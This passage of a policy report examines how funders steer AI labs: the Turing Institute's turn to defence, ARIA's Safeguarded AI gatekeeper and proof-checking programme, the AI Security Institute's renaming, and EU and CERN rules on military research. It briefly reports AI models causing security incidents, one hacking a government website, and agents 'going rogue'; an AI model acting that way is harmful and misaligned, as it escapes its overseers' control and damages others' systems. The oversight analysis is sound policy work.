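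In late November another review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). By then Kyle had left the job and Britain had a new government under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, but Kyle's priorities remained in place.

The institute still does civilian research. Its October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, lists the institute's main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The list omits health, one of the three subjects that the 2024 panel backed. The scientist will develop language models that reduce Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers, and will apply the research in classified settings where required. The institute also expects the scientist to redirect the team's expertise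 as "national priorities evolve".

The institute took on agents more quietly than defence. The same advertisement lists "agentic systems" among the technologies the new scientist will oversee, alongside training models and making them small enough to run on limited hardware. The turn to defence involved a letter from Kyle to the chair, staff protests and public complaints from peers. The institute could add agents as one item in a job description because it had no commitment that prevented it.

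The turn to defence may still increase the demand for agents. In 2025 the government's defence review called greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the armed forces, so the institute's defence customers will often want a system that acts. But an institute devoted to hospitals could also be asked for agents, and a model that only detects submarines from underwater sound would be military but not an agent.

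### Would a stronger institute have resisted?

The government had a reasonable case for intervening. Taxpayers supplied most of the institute's money, the 2024 review had found weaknesses in how it was run, and war in Europe had made defence more urgent. The science ministry told Times Higher Education that the institute's heavy reliance on public funding made it "fair that we have some kind of input".

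But value for money and national need are separate arguments. If an institute wastes money on 104 scattered projects, its funder can insist on fewer and better ones in any field. To justify choosing defence, the funder must also argue that defence needs the money most, or that the institute does it best. Chalmers gave some support for the second claim, writing that people who work in AI respected the institute's defence team more than the rest of it. He also thought the Ministry of Defence was too slow to develop such technology itself.

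Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected to how the government had combined these arguments. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), he said that a focus on defence was serving as cover for a wider failure of the institution, though it was not wrong in itself. He wanted the Turing to give the government dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. According to staff accounts of a meeting that September, managers had said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If so, the Turing was dropping work in which it might have questioned the government's use of AI, because its funder did not value that work.

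Other critics blamed the institute for the intervention. Chalmers said it had recognised the importance of large language models too late and become absorbed in politicised debates about ethics. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called in July 2025 for the government to dismantle and rebuild the institute, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Even some of the institute's defenders wanted its leadership replaced, so a minister could attack it at little political risk.

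A better-run institute would probably have obtained better terms. Kyle could not have relied on complaints about value for money, and the staff and universities might have defended the leaders instead of demanding new ones. With three strong research programmes, the trustees could have offered to expand the defence team while insisting on a fixed budget for the other programmes. They might also have kept the institute's health research.

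Good management alone is much less likely to have let them refuse. Excellent scientists still need salaries, and their success may make a defence ministry more eager to employ them. If everyone had admired the institute but it had still received 80 per cent of its income from the government, Kyle's condition on future investment would have been almost as hard to reject. A weaker institute with a large endowment could have refused more easily, even if it had deserved the criticism.

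The institute's existing defence team also made the change easier. Ministers could ask it to expand work it already did well, and trustees could agree without breaking with the institute's past. Asking a laboratory that had never done military research would have been more conspicuous and probably more expensive. LawZero has this protection against pressure to do defence work, but not against pressure to build agents, which have been in its plans since it started.

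### British AI funding since the letter

British funders have since funded both agents and defence, usually through separate programmes. In February 2026 UKRI announced its first AI strategy, with a record £1.6 billion over four years. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* lists agentic AI among the areas for support, along with explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved. A laboratory that builds predictors could still fit within the strategy, particularly under explainable AI. Unlike Germany's digital minister when he explained his support for LawZero, UKRI does not present agents as a danger that requires an alternative.

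UKRI's wider strategy, published in July, includes £555 million for defence and security, in partnership with the Ministry of Defence, according to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*. The programme will train specialists and give the partners access to dual-use research. UKRI plans to spend nearly three times as much on life sciences, so British research as a whole has not turned to defence as the Turing has. But a laboratory that loses a civilian grant can now apply to another large programme.

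The government has also become a customer. On 2 December 2026 it announced the first two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, its programme for supporting British AI companies. The table lists these contracts with other recent funding. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) describes the Cyber Shield, and the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes the contracts.

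| Programme | Public money | Agents | Defence or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI strategy | £1.6 billion | One of several named priorities | Not a named AI priority |
| UKRI's defence and security programme | £555 million | Not specified | Yes, with the Ministry of Defence |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Yes, a network that uses AI agents | Civil and national cyber defence |
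| Sovereign AI contract with Arondite | £3.1 million | Possibly, within military mission software | Yes, for the armed forces |
| Sovereign AI contract with Doubleword | £2 million | No, it runs models more cheaply | No, for general government use |

Two small contracts are too few to establish a pattern, and Doubleword's work is plainly civilian. However, the scheme's sister fund has also invested in Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems. Agon's work combines the moves toward agents and military work, which have mostly been separate in the Turing's history.

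Arondite's contract could matter to laboratories that never apply for defence money. The company already supplies the Royal Navy and other forces with Cobalt, a platform for coordinating missions. It will build software that lets the Ministry of Defence swap one AI model for another without replacing the underlying systems. This will make the armed forces less dependent on any single supplier, which is sensible. It will also make a supplier's refusal less effective, because the ministry could replace a model whose makers objected to its use.

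## Britain's ARIA and AI Security Institute

When Peter Kyle wrote to the Turing Institute, his ministry was also responsible for two other publicly funded bodies that work on AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for ambitious research in many fields and has its own Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models before companies release them, was part of the ministry. In February 2025 Kyle gave the institute a new name and a narrower remit without needing Parliament's consent. There is no public record of him asking ARIA to change anything.

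Neither body has ever had a non-agentic mandate or a rule against military work. They are useful to compare because they do similar research for the same government under very different legal protection.

### What the ARIA Act protects

Parliament created ARIA as a British version of DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, but did not attach it to the armed forces. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA may do or fund research in any science or technology, and may favour projects that could bring large benefits but have a high risk of failure. It must consider the benefit to Britain's economy, innovation or quality of life. Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light* points out that the Act names no fields of research. ARIA is therefore free to fund or refuse both agents and defence projects.

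Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation until ten years after its founding Act became law. The *Explanatory Notes* (2022) give that date as 24 February 2022, so the protection lasts until February 2032. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA by regulation must consult it and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A government with a majority could pass a new Act sooner, but it would have to defend the closure in public.

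The ten-year rule does not protect ARIA's income. The Act allows the minister to make grants, with or without conditions, but does not require any, so ARIA could in theory exist until 2032 with nothing to spend. Governments have been generous, however, with at least £800 million for the first four years and a pledge of at least £1 billion in the June 2025 spending review, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

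Appointments give ministers more influence. The minister chooses ARIA's chair and most of its other non-executive members, and can remove them for any reason the minister considers appropriate. Non-executives must outnumber executives. The chair appoints the chief executive for a term of no more than five years, and a minister can block or dismiss an executive only on grounds of national security. A minister who disliked ARIA's research could not dismiss the chief executive for it, but could replace the chair and wait for the chief executive's term to end.

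The same national security exception applies to all of ARIA's work. A minister who considers it "necessary or expedient" for national security can direct how ARIA carries out its functions, and ARIA must obey. The Act does not require the minister to publish such a direction, and Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders might never learn of one.

ARIA is therefore much better protected against commercial pressure than against military pressure. A minister who wanted ARIA to fund AI agents for British companies to sell could not order it to do so, and would have to work through grant conditions or a new chair. The minister could, however, issue a direction if the same agents were for the armed forces. A minister might also argue that Britain's economic strength is a matter of national security, and British courts are usually reluctant to overrule ministers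 on what security requires.

Kyle had more formal power over ARIA than over the Turing Institute, whose leaders he could neither appoint nor direct. ARIA's reputation probably helped it get better treatment, since no reviewer had called its governance unfit for purpose. Less formal influence over ARIA is also possible. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) negotiated with the agency, creates no legal powers, but both sides promise to keep to it.

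### How a gatekeeper would check an AI's actions

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits. The gatekeeper is the central idea of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). A gatekeeper needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

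The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions would affect its surroundings. The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, each proposed action will meet the specification. It also produces a certificate that others can check.

For example, an AI might balance a regional electricity grid. The world model estimates a 2 in 10,000 chance of a blackout tonight if the AI does nothing, and the specification lets any action add at most 1 in 10,000. The AI proposes to shut down a power station for repairs. The verifier proves that the chance of a blackout would then be at most 2.5 in 10,000, so the gatekeeper allows it. For a second, cheaper plan, the verifier can prove only that the chance is below 5 in 10,000. The gatekeeper blocks this plan because the AI has not shown that it is safe, even though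 the true risk may be lower.

Experts often cannot agree on a single probability, so the programme's mathematics is meant to let the world model hold a range of values. If engineers think a cable's chance of failing is between 1 and 3 in 10,000, a cautious verifier will use the higher figure.

Scientist AI, used as a guardrail, would do a similar job to the gatekeeper, but it would estimate the risk from theories it had learned instead of relying on a proof. A proof is stronger evidence than an estimate if the world model is accurate, but it covers only what is in the model. If the engineers forgot to include that heatwaves weaken cables, their certificate will give little assurance of safety in a heatwave. The specification can also be wrong, and nobody can prove mathematically how much risk a town ought to accept.

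Dalrymple wanted to show that AI with a gatekeeper could be useful in safety-critical industries, and so persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only with a gatekeeper in place.

### ARIA changes course

The programme originally had three parts. One built the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and the last would test the results in industry. In June 2025 ARIA advertised £18 million for a single team to lead the second part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By the end of November ARIA had cancelled the competition.

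Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve. He told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and Ilan Gur, the chief executive, agreed. ARIA moved the money, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools.

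In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects in physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that AI progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role that year, and Nora Ammann, the other colleague in that conversation, took over the programme.

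Ammann gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis she published in May 2026. An international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. This is sensible because a gatekeeper restrains only the agents of people who choose to use one, whereas secure software also protects its users from everyone else's agents.

In the new plan, fleets of AI agents write software and a proof that it meets its specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a false proof should fail the check. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing such proofs for large systems has taken too much human labour, but she expects AI to change that.

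The pace of the technology best explains these changes. Dalrymple describes a specific technical judgment and names the people who decided, none of whom is a minister. A minister who wanted more security work would also have had little reason to cancel a competition just before it ended. However, the account comes from ARIA, which has an interest in appearing independent, and a secret direction from a minister would leave little evidence.

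Kathleen Fisher may have had some influence. She had led HACMS, and Dalrymple knew she was about to succeed Gur as chief executive when he proposed a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Software security was also an obvious place to start, however. International politics mattered too, since Ammann cites the fading hope of agreement between governments, but that isn't pressure from a funder.

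ARIA moved closer to agents without any known request from a minister. In 2024 the gatekeeper was meant to restrain agents. By 2026 the programme was designing its tools mainly for agents to use, and ARIA hoped these tools would make AI safe in areas that now require human oversight at every step. Some of the research is supposed to help people follow and correct what the agents do, but a few people would supervise a great many agents.

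Dalrymple also wants leading AI companies to train their next models on the programme's tools. He calls this a "win-win" because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable, and a strict proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests. The same training would probably make commercial agents better programmers. A laboratory with a non-agentic mandate would have to decide whether it could accept helping to improve those agents, even if its own staff never built one.

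The move toward military work is much smaller. Dalrymple's examples of what needs protection are power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA will release the tools as open source, so armed forces can use them too, and verified software would protect a drone from hacking as well as it would a power station.

The Act protected Dalrymple's freedom to change his mind, and he may well have been right to change it. But it would also have protected a director who abandoned gatekeepers for a worse reason. A non-agentic laboratory governed by a similar Act would be fairly safe from ministers who wanted commercial agents, but its own managers could still decide to build agents.

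### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international AI Safety Summit. According to eWeek, its original task was to examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

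The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office on crimes involving AI. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

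The government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus but kept the risk of losing control of AI. In a statement ten days after the Munich announcement, it cited the international safety report led by Bengio and warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. If so, the main effect of Kyle's change was to remove a promise that the institute had done little to keep. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI and society, was disappointed by what he saw as a pivot from safety to national security. He connected it with Britain's refusal a few days earlier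 to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of advanced AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). That may prove right, but the partnership alone is weak evidence, because an institute that tests whether a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons needs the expertise of people such as defence scientists. A project in which the institute improved a model for the armed forces instead of testing it would be clearer evidence.

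The institute already works closely with agents, because the only way to find out what an agent will do is to run it. A strict ban on agent loops would stop much of its most useful research. A non-agentic laboratory that wanted to test its guardrail would need an exception to such a ban for controlled experiments.

### A new ministry and more money

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister, in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. This did not affect ARIA's legal protection, because its Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any minister with that title.

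| | ARIA | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own Act | None of its own; part of the Cabinet Office |
| Who can close it | Parliament, by a new Act; from 2032 a minister, with the approval of both Houses | The government, without a vote |
| Who chooses its leaders | A minister appoints the chair, who appoints the chief executive | The government |
| When ministers can direct its work | For national security | At any time |
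| Source of money | Government grants, which may carry conditions | The budget of its ministry |

Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* But the move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister. In September Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Few research bodies can get a prime minister's attention so easily, though an adviser who works for him may find it harder to criticise him.

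In June 2025, a few months after the institute was renamed, ministers initially set its budget for the four years from 2026–27 at £60 million a year. According to DSIT, this was a 9 per cent cut before inflation from the £66 million budgeted for 2025–26.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that the institute will use the money to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. The announcement gives no timetable, but if the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned.

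Professional Security (2026) reports that the same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. AI security as a whole received more than £415 million of a package worth at least £700 million, by techUK's count.

### Did security language help?

Describing its work as security narrowed the institute's official remit. A model that discriminates against benefit claimants by race harms people without attacking anyone, so it is easy to leave out of a security programme. Research on loss of control was much less affected. An AI agent that escapes its developers' control and breaks into a hospital's computers is both a safety failure and a cyber attack, so a minister can fund research on it as either safety or security.

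It is harder to show that security language won the institute money. Sunak's government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with safety as its central purpose. The institute also survived the 2024 change from a Conservative to a Labour government before Kyle renamed it, and its annual budget fell after the renaming.

Events in 2026 better explain the later increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. A rogue OpenAI model had also hacked an Australian government website. The industry group techUK had asked for more funding for the institute. The institute could have made the same case to Healey with "safety" still in its name, although the new name may have made it easier for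 him to include the money in a Budget that put national security first.

The American case better supports the argument about staying power. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The administration was openly hostile to much of what it called AI safety, so the new name and narrower remit may have saved the body from closure. British ministers never showed that hostility, so the UK institute needed such protection less.

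Security language could harm these bodies more later, when the government asks them to judge its own agents. The October Budget funded agents to defend Britain's computer networks. If a team with an ARIA grant found that those agents sometimes attack harmless systems, it could normally publish the result without a minister's permission, unless its contract or a national security direction prevented it. Researchers at the AI Security Institute are part of the government that bought the agents, and a minister could keep the same finding secret on the grounds that publishing it would help Britain's enemies. That might be true, which would make the decision very hard for outsiders to challenge.

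## The European Union's civilian-only rule for research funding

Unlike the laboratories and agencies described so far, the European Union has a published rule against military work. It applies to the EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, which funds projects at universities, institutes and companies. Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) requires research in the programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The programme ends in 2027, and in June 2026 the EU's governments agreed on a text for its successor that leaves the rule out.

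### How Article 7 works

Article 7 also forbids officials from moving money between the civilian programme and the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development. The Fund is legally part of Horizon Europe but has its own regulation and budget. Its budget for 2021–2027 is €9.5 billion, compared with €86.1 billion for the civilian programme. Lawmakers can still change the size of either budget, and in 2024 they added €1.5 billion to the Fund's.

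Under the European Union's regulation for the Fund, a research project must focus exclusively on defence, which is the opposite of Article 7's requirement. A team that openly wants to build one model for both hospitals and armies therefore fits neither programme very well.

Screening starts with the applicants. On the standard form, they declare that their proposal is exclusively civilian and that they will obey export law if the work involves dual-use items, according to the Marie Sklodowska-Curie Actions blog's *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024). Under the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), eligibility depends on the research's intended use, and anything intended for military use is ineligible.

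Dual-use technology can pass this test. *Dual use in Horizon Europe*, a set of training slides, gives the example of a company developing augmented-reality glasses that reveal hidden hazards. Soldiers could use the glasses, but the project is eligible because its purpose is to rescue civilians. Defence companies and military organisations may also join projects that have a civilian purpose.

Intentions are hard to check. Suppose two teams submit the same plan for a model that helps drones navigate without satellite signals, one citing mountain rescue as the purpose and the other infantry. Only the first is eligible, so a team with both uses in mind has a good reason to mention only rescue.

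The rule restricts the funder much more tightly. A Commission official cannot publish a call for military AI under the civilian programme, or tell a laboratory that its next Horizon grant depends on doing more defence work. Peter Kyle could make the Turing Institute's future funding depend on more defence work because no British law prevented it.

Article 7 covers only the funded research, not what others later do with the results. Article 14 of the same regulation requires open access to publications, so any defence ministry can read them. The EU is now also preparing to fund the adaptation of civilian technology for military use. In October 2026 the European Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million programme for smaller defence companies that will also support such projects, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026).

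### The first exceptions

The Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages the programme, reopened the question in a white paper in January 2024. It said the EU could support dual-use research by doing more within the existing rules, dropping the civilian-only rule in selected parts of the next programme, or creating a separate fund for dual-use technology.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), which took effect in December 2025, makes two exceptions to Article 7 within the current programme, Horizon Europe. Both concern the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of the programme that finances start-ups and other small companies with risky technology. The EIC's ordinary grants and investments can now support products with possible military uses, as long as the project also advances a civilian use. A second EIC scheme, which invests in companies that are trying to grow, can support critical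 defence technologies outright.

In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers justified doing this on the grounds that Russia's war against Ukraine had made defence innovation urgent, private investors considered defence companies risky, and the European Defence Fund could not buy shares in them directly. They also wrote that the existing division between civilian and defence money might leave companies unsure which programme would support a dual-use product. These are reasonable arguments for financing defence start-ups, but weaker ones for using a civilian research budget, since lawmakers could have let the Defence Fund buy shares.

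Lawmakers described the change as a "targeted exception" that would not prejudge the next programme, and required the Commission to monitor its use. Parliament approved it by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025) reports. In 2026 the Commission opened the EIC's funding to defence and dual-use technology. Companies can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million in fields including AI and robotics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*.

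Article 7 still binds universities and public laboratories, but their spin-off companies have more freedom. A professor with an ordinary Horizon grant cannot design a flood-prediction model for military planners, but if the professor founds a company, the company can ask the EIC for money to develop the same model for both civil protection agencies and armies.

### The programme for 2028–2034

In July 2025, five months before those exceptions became law, the Commission published its plan for the next programme. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the 2021 regulation, including Article 7, and allow the new programme to support dual-use projects. This goes further than the white paper's second option, which would have dropped the rule only in selected parts.

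When research ministers discussed the plan that September, they accepted dual-use projects in view of the geopolitical situation but wanted conditions to limit them, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Some members of the European Parliament were more worried when the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, presented the proposal to them two weeks later. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal* lists dual use among their concerns.

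On 26 June 2026 the Council of the EU, where the governments vote, unanimously adopted its position on everything in the programme except the budget. Under Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the programme will be "dual-use by design". Some calls for proposals will be reserved for dual-use technologies, and applicants to open calls may also propose dual-use work. Article 5 replaces Article 7 as the list of the programme's principles, and it contains neither the civilian-only rule nor the ban on moving money to defence.

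This changes whether applicants benefit from stating a military purpose. Until 2027, a university team that states one is ineligible for a grant. After that, a team applying to a reserved call will presumably be eligible only if its research has both military and civilian uses. The Council's text does not define dual use in its list of terms, so much will depend on how the Commission words each call. The list does define research security, which includes preventing the transfer of critical knowledge to military or intelligence services in third countries. The governments thus fund research that their own forces can use while treating military use abroad as a risk.

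The EIC could also continue to finance companies with a defence focus. According to a cover note in the same *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the governments want to cap this spending at a share of the programme's innovation budget. Article 5 sets no similar cap on dual-use research elsewhere in the programme. Purely military research would continue in a separate programme under a planned European Competitiveness Fund for industry.

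Parliament is further behind. Its industry and research committee adopted a position on 10 November 2026, two months late, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The committee wants to raise the budget from the Commission's €175 billion to €200 billion and protect the independence of the EIC and the European Research Council, which funds basic research. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* describes these demands at length but reports none on dual use.

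In its position on the Competitiveness Fund, the committee asked for a specific defence research programme with its own mix of grants and investments for defence start-ups, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase*. If Parliament gets this, defence companies will need the EIC much less, and members who want to keep the research programme civilian will have a better argument.

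By mid-November the full Parliament had not yet approved the committee's mandate, and the governments had not settled the budget. Parliament could still try to restore the civilian-only rule in the negotiations, because it and the governments must both agree on the regulation. It will probably not succeed in full, because the governments were unanimous and more than three-quarters of the members who took part in the December 2025 vote supported the first exceptions.

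### Dual-use research and military research

Many of the rule's defenders have stopped arguing for an exclusively civilian programme and now try to keep purely military research out. In neutral Austria, for example, science minister Eva-Maria Holzleitner told a parliamentary committee that the programme would open to dual-use research so that Europe would depend less on others for key technologies. Austria had insisted that other programmes pay for purely military research and pressed for research on peace and conflict, according to OTS's *Holzleitner* (2026).

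Udice, an association of French research universities, has asked lawmakers for a similar distinction, between "dual" and "military" research, and for clarity about what either would mean for partners outside the EU. Its note, *The latest developments in European negotiations* (2026), accepts that defence and dual-use research have become European priorities. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) found the Council's version better than the Commission's proposal but still had concerns about the programme's governance and openness.

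The distinction works fairly well for products with a few known uses, such as a missile, which is military, or a thermal camera, which may be dual-use. It works badly for a general AI model, which can summarise both medical records and intelligence reports. If dual use means that an army could use the technology, every capable model qualifies, but most academic models do not if it means that the developers plan a military use. Under Article 7, a university can train a general model as long as its own purpose is civilian. The Council's text does not make clear whether the same model would count as dual-use.

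Concern about foreign partners is also well founded. The December 2025 regulation already allows the Commission to limit dual-use projects to companies from the EU and selected partner countries. Canada joined the part of Horizon Europe that funds collaborative research in 2024, so LawZero could in principle seek a grant through Montréal as well as Berlin. If more calls become dual-use and the Commission applies similar limits to them, the Montréal staff could lose access to projects that remain open to their Berlin colleagues. A turn to dual-use research could therefore make it harder even for a laboratory that never does military work to produce AI as a global public good.

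Katayun Pracher-Hilander, a member of parliament for Austria's right-wing Freedom Party, raised another objection. She feared that the new structure would let the Commission prescribe the direction of research far more than before, and asked how scientists with politically unwelcome questions would get money. Her concern about academic freedom applies to agents as much as to weapons, because a Commission that can steer researchers toward sovereignty can also steer them toward agents, and Article 7 does not prevent this.

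### RAISE and publicly funded AI models

The EU's closest equivalent to the Genesis Mission is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million from Horizon Europe. It is meant to give scientists who use or develop AI better access to computing power, data, training and funding. Because Horizon Europe funds it, its projects must be civilian until that programme ends. Genesis, by contrast, included national security from the start.

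The table applies the current rule and the Council's text to four invented projects at a university.

| Project | Horizon Europe until 2027 | Open calls from 2028 | Dual-use calls from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the shapes of proteins for drug research | Eligible | Eligible | Only with a military use as well |
| Agent that runs the robots in a drug laboratory | Eligible | Eligible | Only with a military use as well |
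| Model that predicts how buildings collapse, for rescue teams and armies | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Agent that flies search drones, for rescue teams and armies | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The second and fourth projects are agents, and the answers for each are the same as for the non-agentic model above it. Article 7 would allow RAISE to spend its whole budget on agents for chemistry and biology, but not to fund a non-agentic guardrail intended for military drones.

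These laws don't make agents a goal either. The Council's preamble calls for "responsible, ethical, and human-centric" use of AI, which might count against an unsupervised agent, but a preamble cannot create a prohibition. The December 2025 regulation mentions AI many times but never AI agents. The closest it comes is listing unmanned air, land and sea vehicles among the applications for another programme, Digital Europe.

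The laws leave this choice to the work programmes and calls for proposals, in which the Commission sets out what it will fund. Parliament's committee wants a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities and help draft calls. The governments want a larger role in setting the programme's strategy. The outcome of that dispute could easily matter more to a laboratory with a non-agentic mandate than the loss of Article 7.

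EU lawmakers have barred Horizon Europe from funding human reproductive cloning, whatever its purpose. So far they have not excluded the building of AI agents. They could do so in the same way, although they would have to define an agent and make an exception for safety tests.

The rule also covers only part of what goes into a large AI model, which needs computers as well as researchers. The EU plans to support AI Gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most advanced models, through Digital Europe and a programme for infrastructure. Neither is bound by Article 7. In the preamble to the December 2025 regulation, lawmakers call the Gigafactories key infrastructure for a "rapid expansion of the power of AI in defence technologies". A university could therefore use Horizon money to train a civilian model on a machine that the EU built partly for defence. The grant would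 still prohibit military research, but the university would compete with defence companies for computing time. Scientists who share computers with the US weapons laboratories are in much the same position.

### A rule that expires every seven years

Article 7 came up for renewal because EU research programmes last only as long as the EU's seven-year budget. Lawmakers put the same civilian-only rule into Horizon 2020, the programme for 2014–2020, as the European Commission's *Explanatory note on exclusive focus on civil applications* describes, and included it again in Horizon Europe in 2021. The rule would lapse unless a majority voted to include it in the regulation for the programme starting in 2028.

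The rule did not stay intact for the full seven years. The Commission proposed the exceptions for start-ups in April 2025, and they took effect eight months later, with two years of the programme left. The fixed term set an end date for the rule but did not protect it from change before then, so it was a weaker safeguard than ARIA's ten-year protection from closure.

Researchers with existing grants will have some protection, since a grant agreement normally keeps its original conditions. A four-year project that starts in late 2027 should stay civilian until 2031, even if another laboratory is by then doing dual-use work under a newer grant. But this protects only the project, because Article 7 never bound the institution that received the money. A university could always run a civilian project under Horizon Europe alongside a military one under the Defence Fund.

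Seven years is also a short time for a new laboratory. One that opened in 2026 and planned its research for the next 15 years would work under at least three EU research programmes and depend on a favourable majority each time. By contrast, CERN's limit on military work is in a treaty that has no end date and binds the whole organisation.

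## CERN's ban on military work and the civil clauses of German universities

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has operated under a ban on military work since its founding treaty came into force in 1954. In 1986 the University of Bremen adopted a similar ban, called a civil clause, and dozens of German universities followed. By late 2026, Kassel had dropped its civil clause, politicians in Bremen were trying to abolish theirs, and Bavaria had made such clauses illegal.

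### What the CERN convention requires

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the organisation to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article also limits CERN to a short list of activities, mainly running laboratories for research on high-energy particles and helping scientists from different countries work together.

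Member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the Council, which governs CERN. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote, the same as Slovenia. Two-thirds of all member states must approve a new research programme or the appointment of a director-general. To amend the convention, the Council must recommend a change, and every member state must then accept it in writing.

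CERN had 25 members after Slovenia joined in 2025, so nine countries could block a new programme and one could block an amendment. If each government independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to drop the military ban, the chance that all 25 would agree would be about 7 per cent (0.9 to the power of 25). Real governments influence one another, which would raise the figure, but a neutral country such as Austria could still stop the change alone.

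Other articles of the convention protect CERN's staff and funding. Employees may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. CERN may accept gifts only if the donor's conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes, so a defence ministry could not make a donation conditional on weapons work. Disagreements between member states about the meaning of the convention can go to the International Court of Justice.

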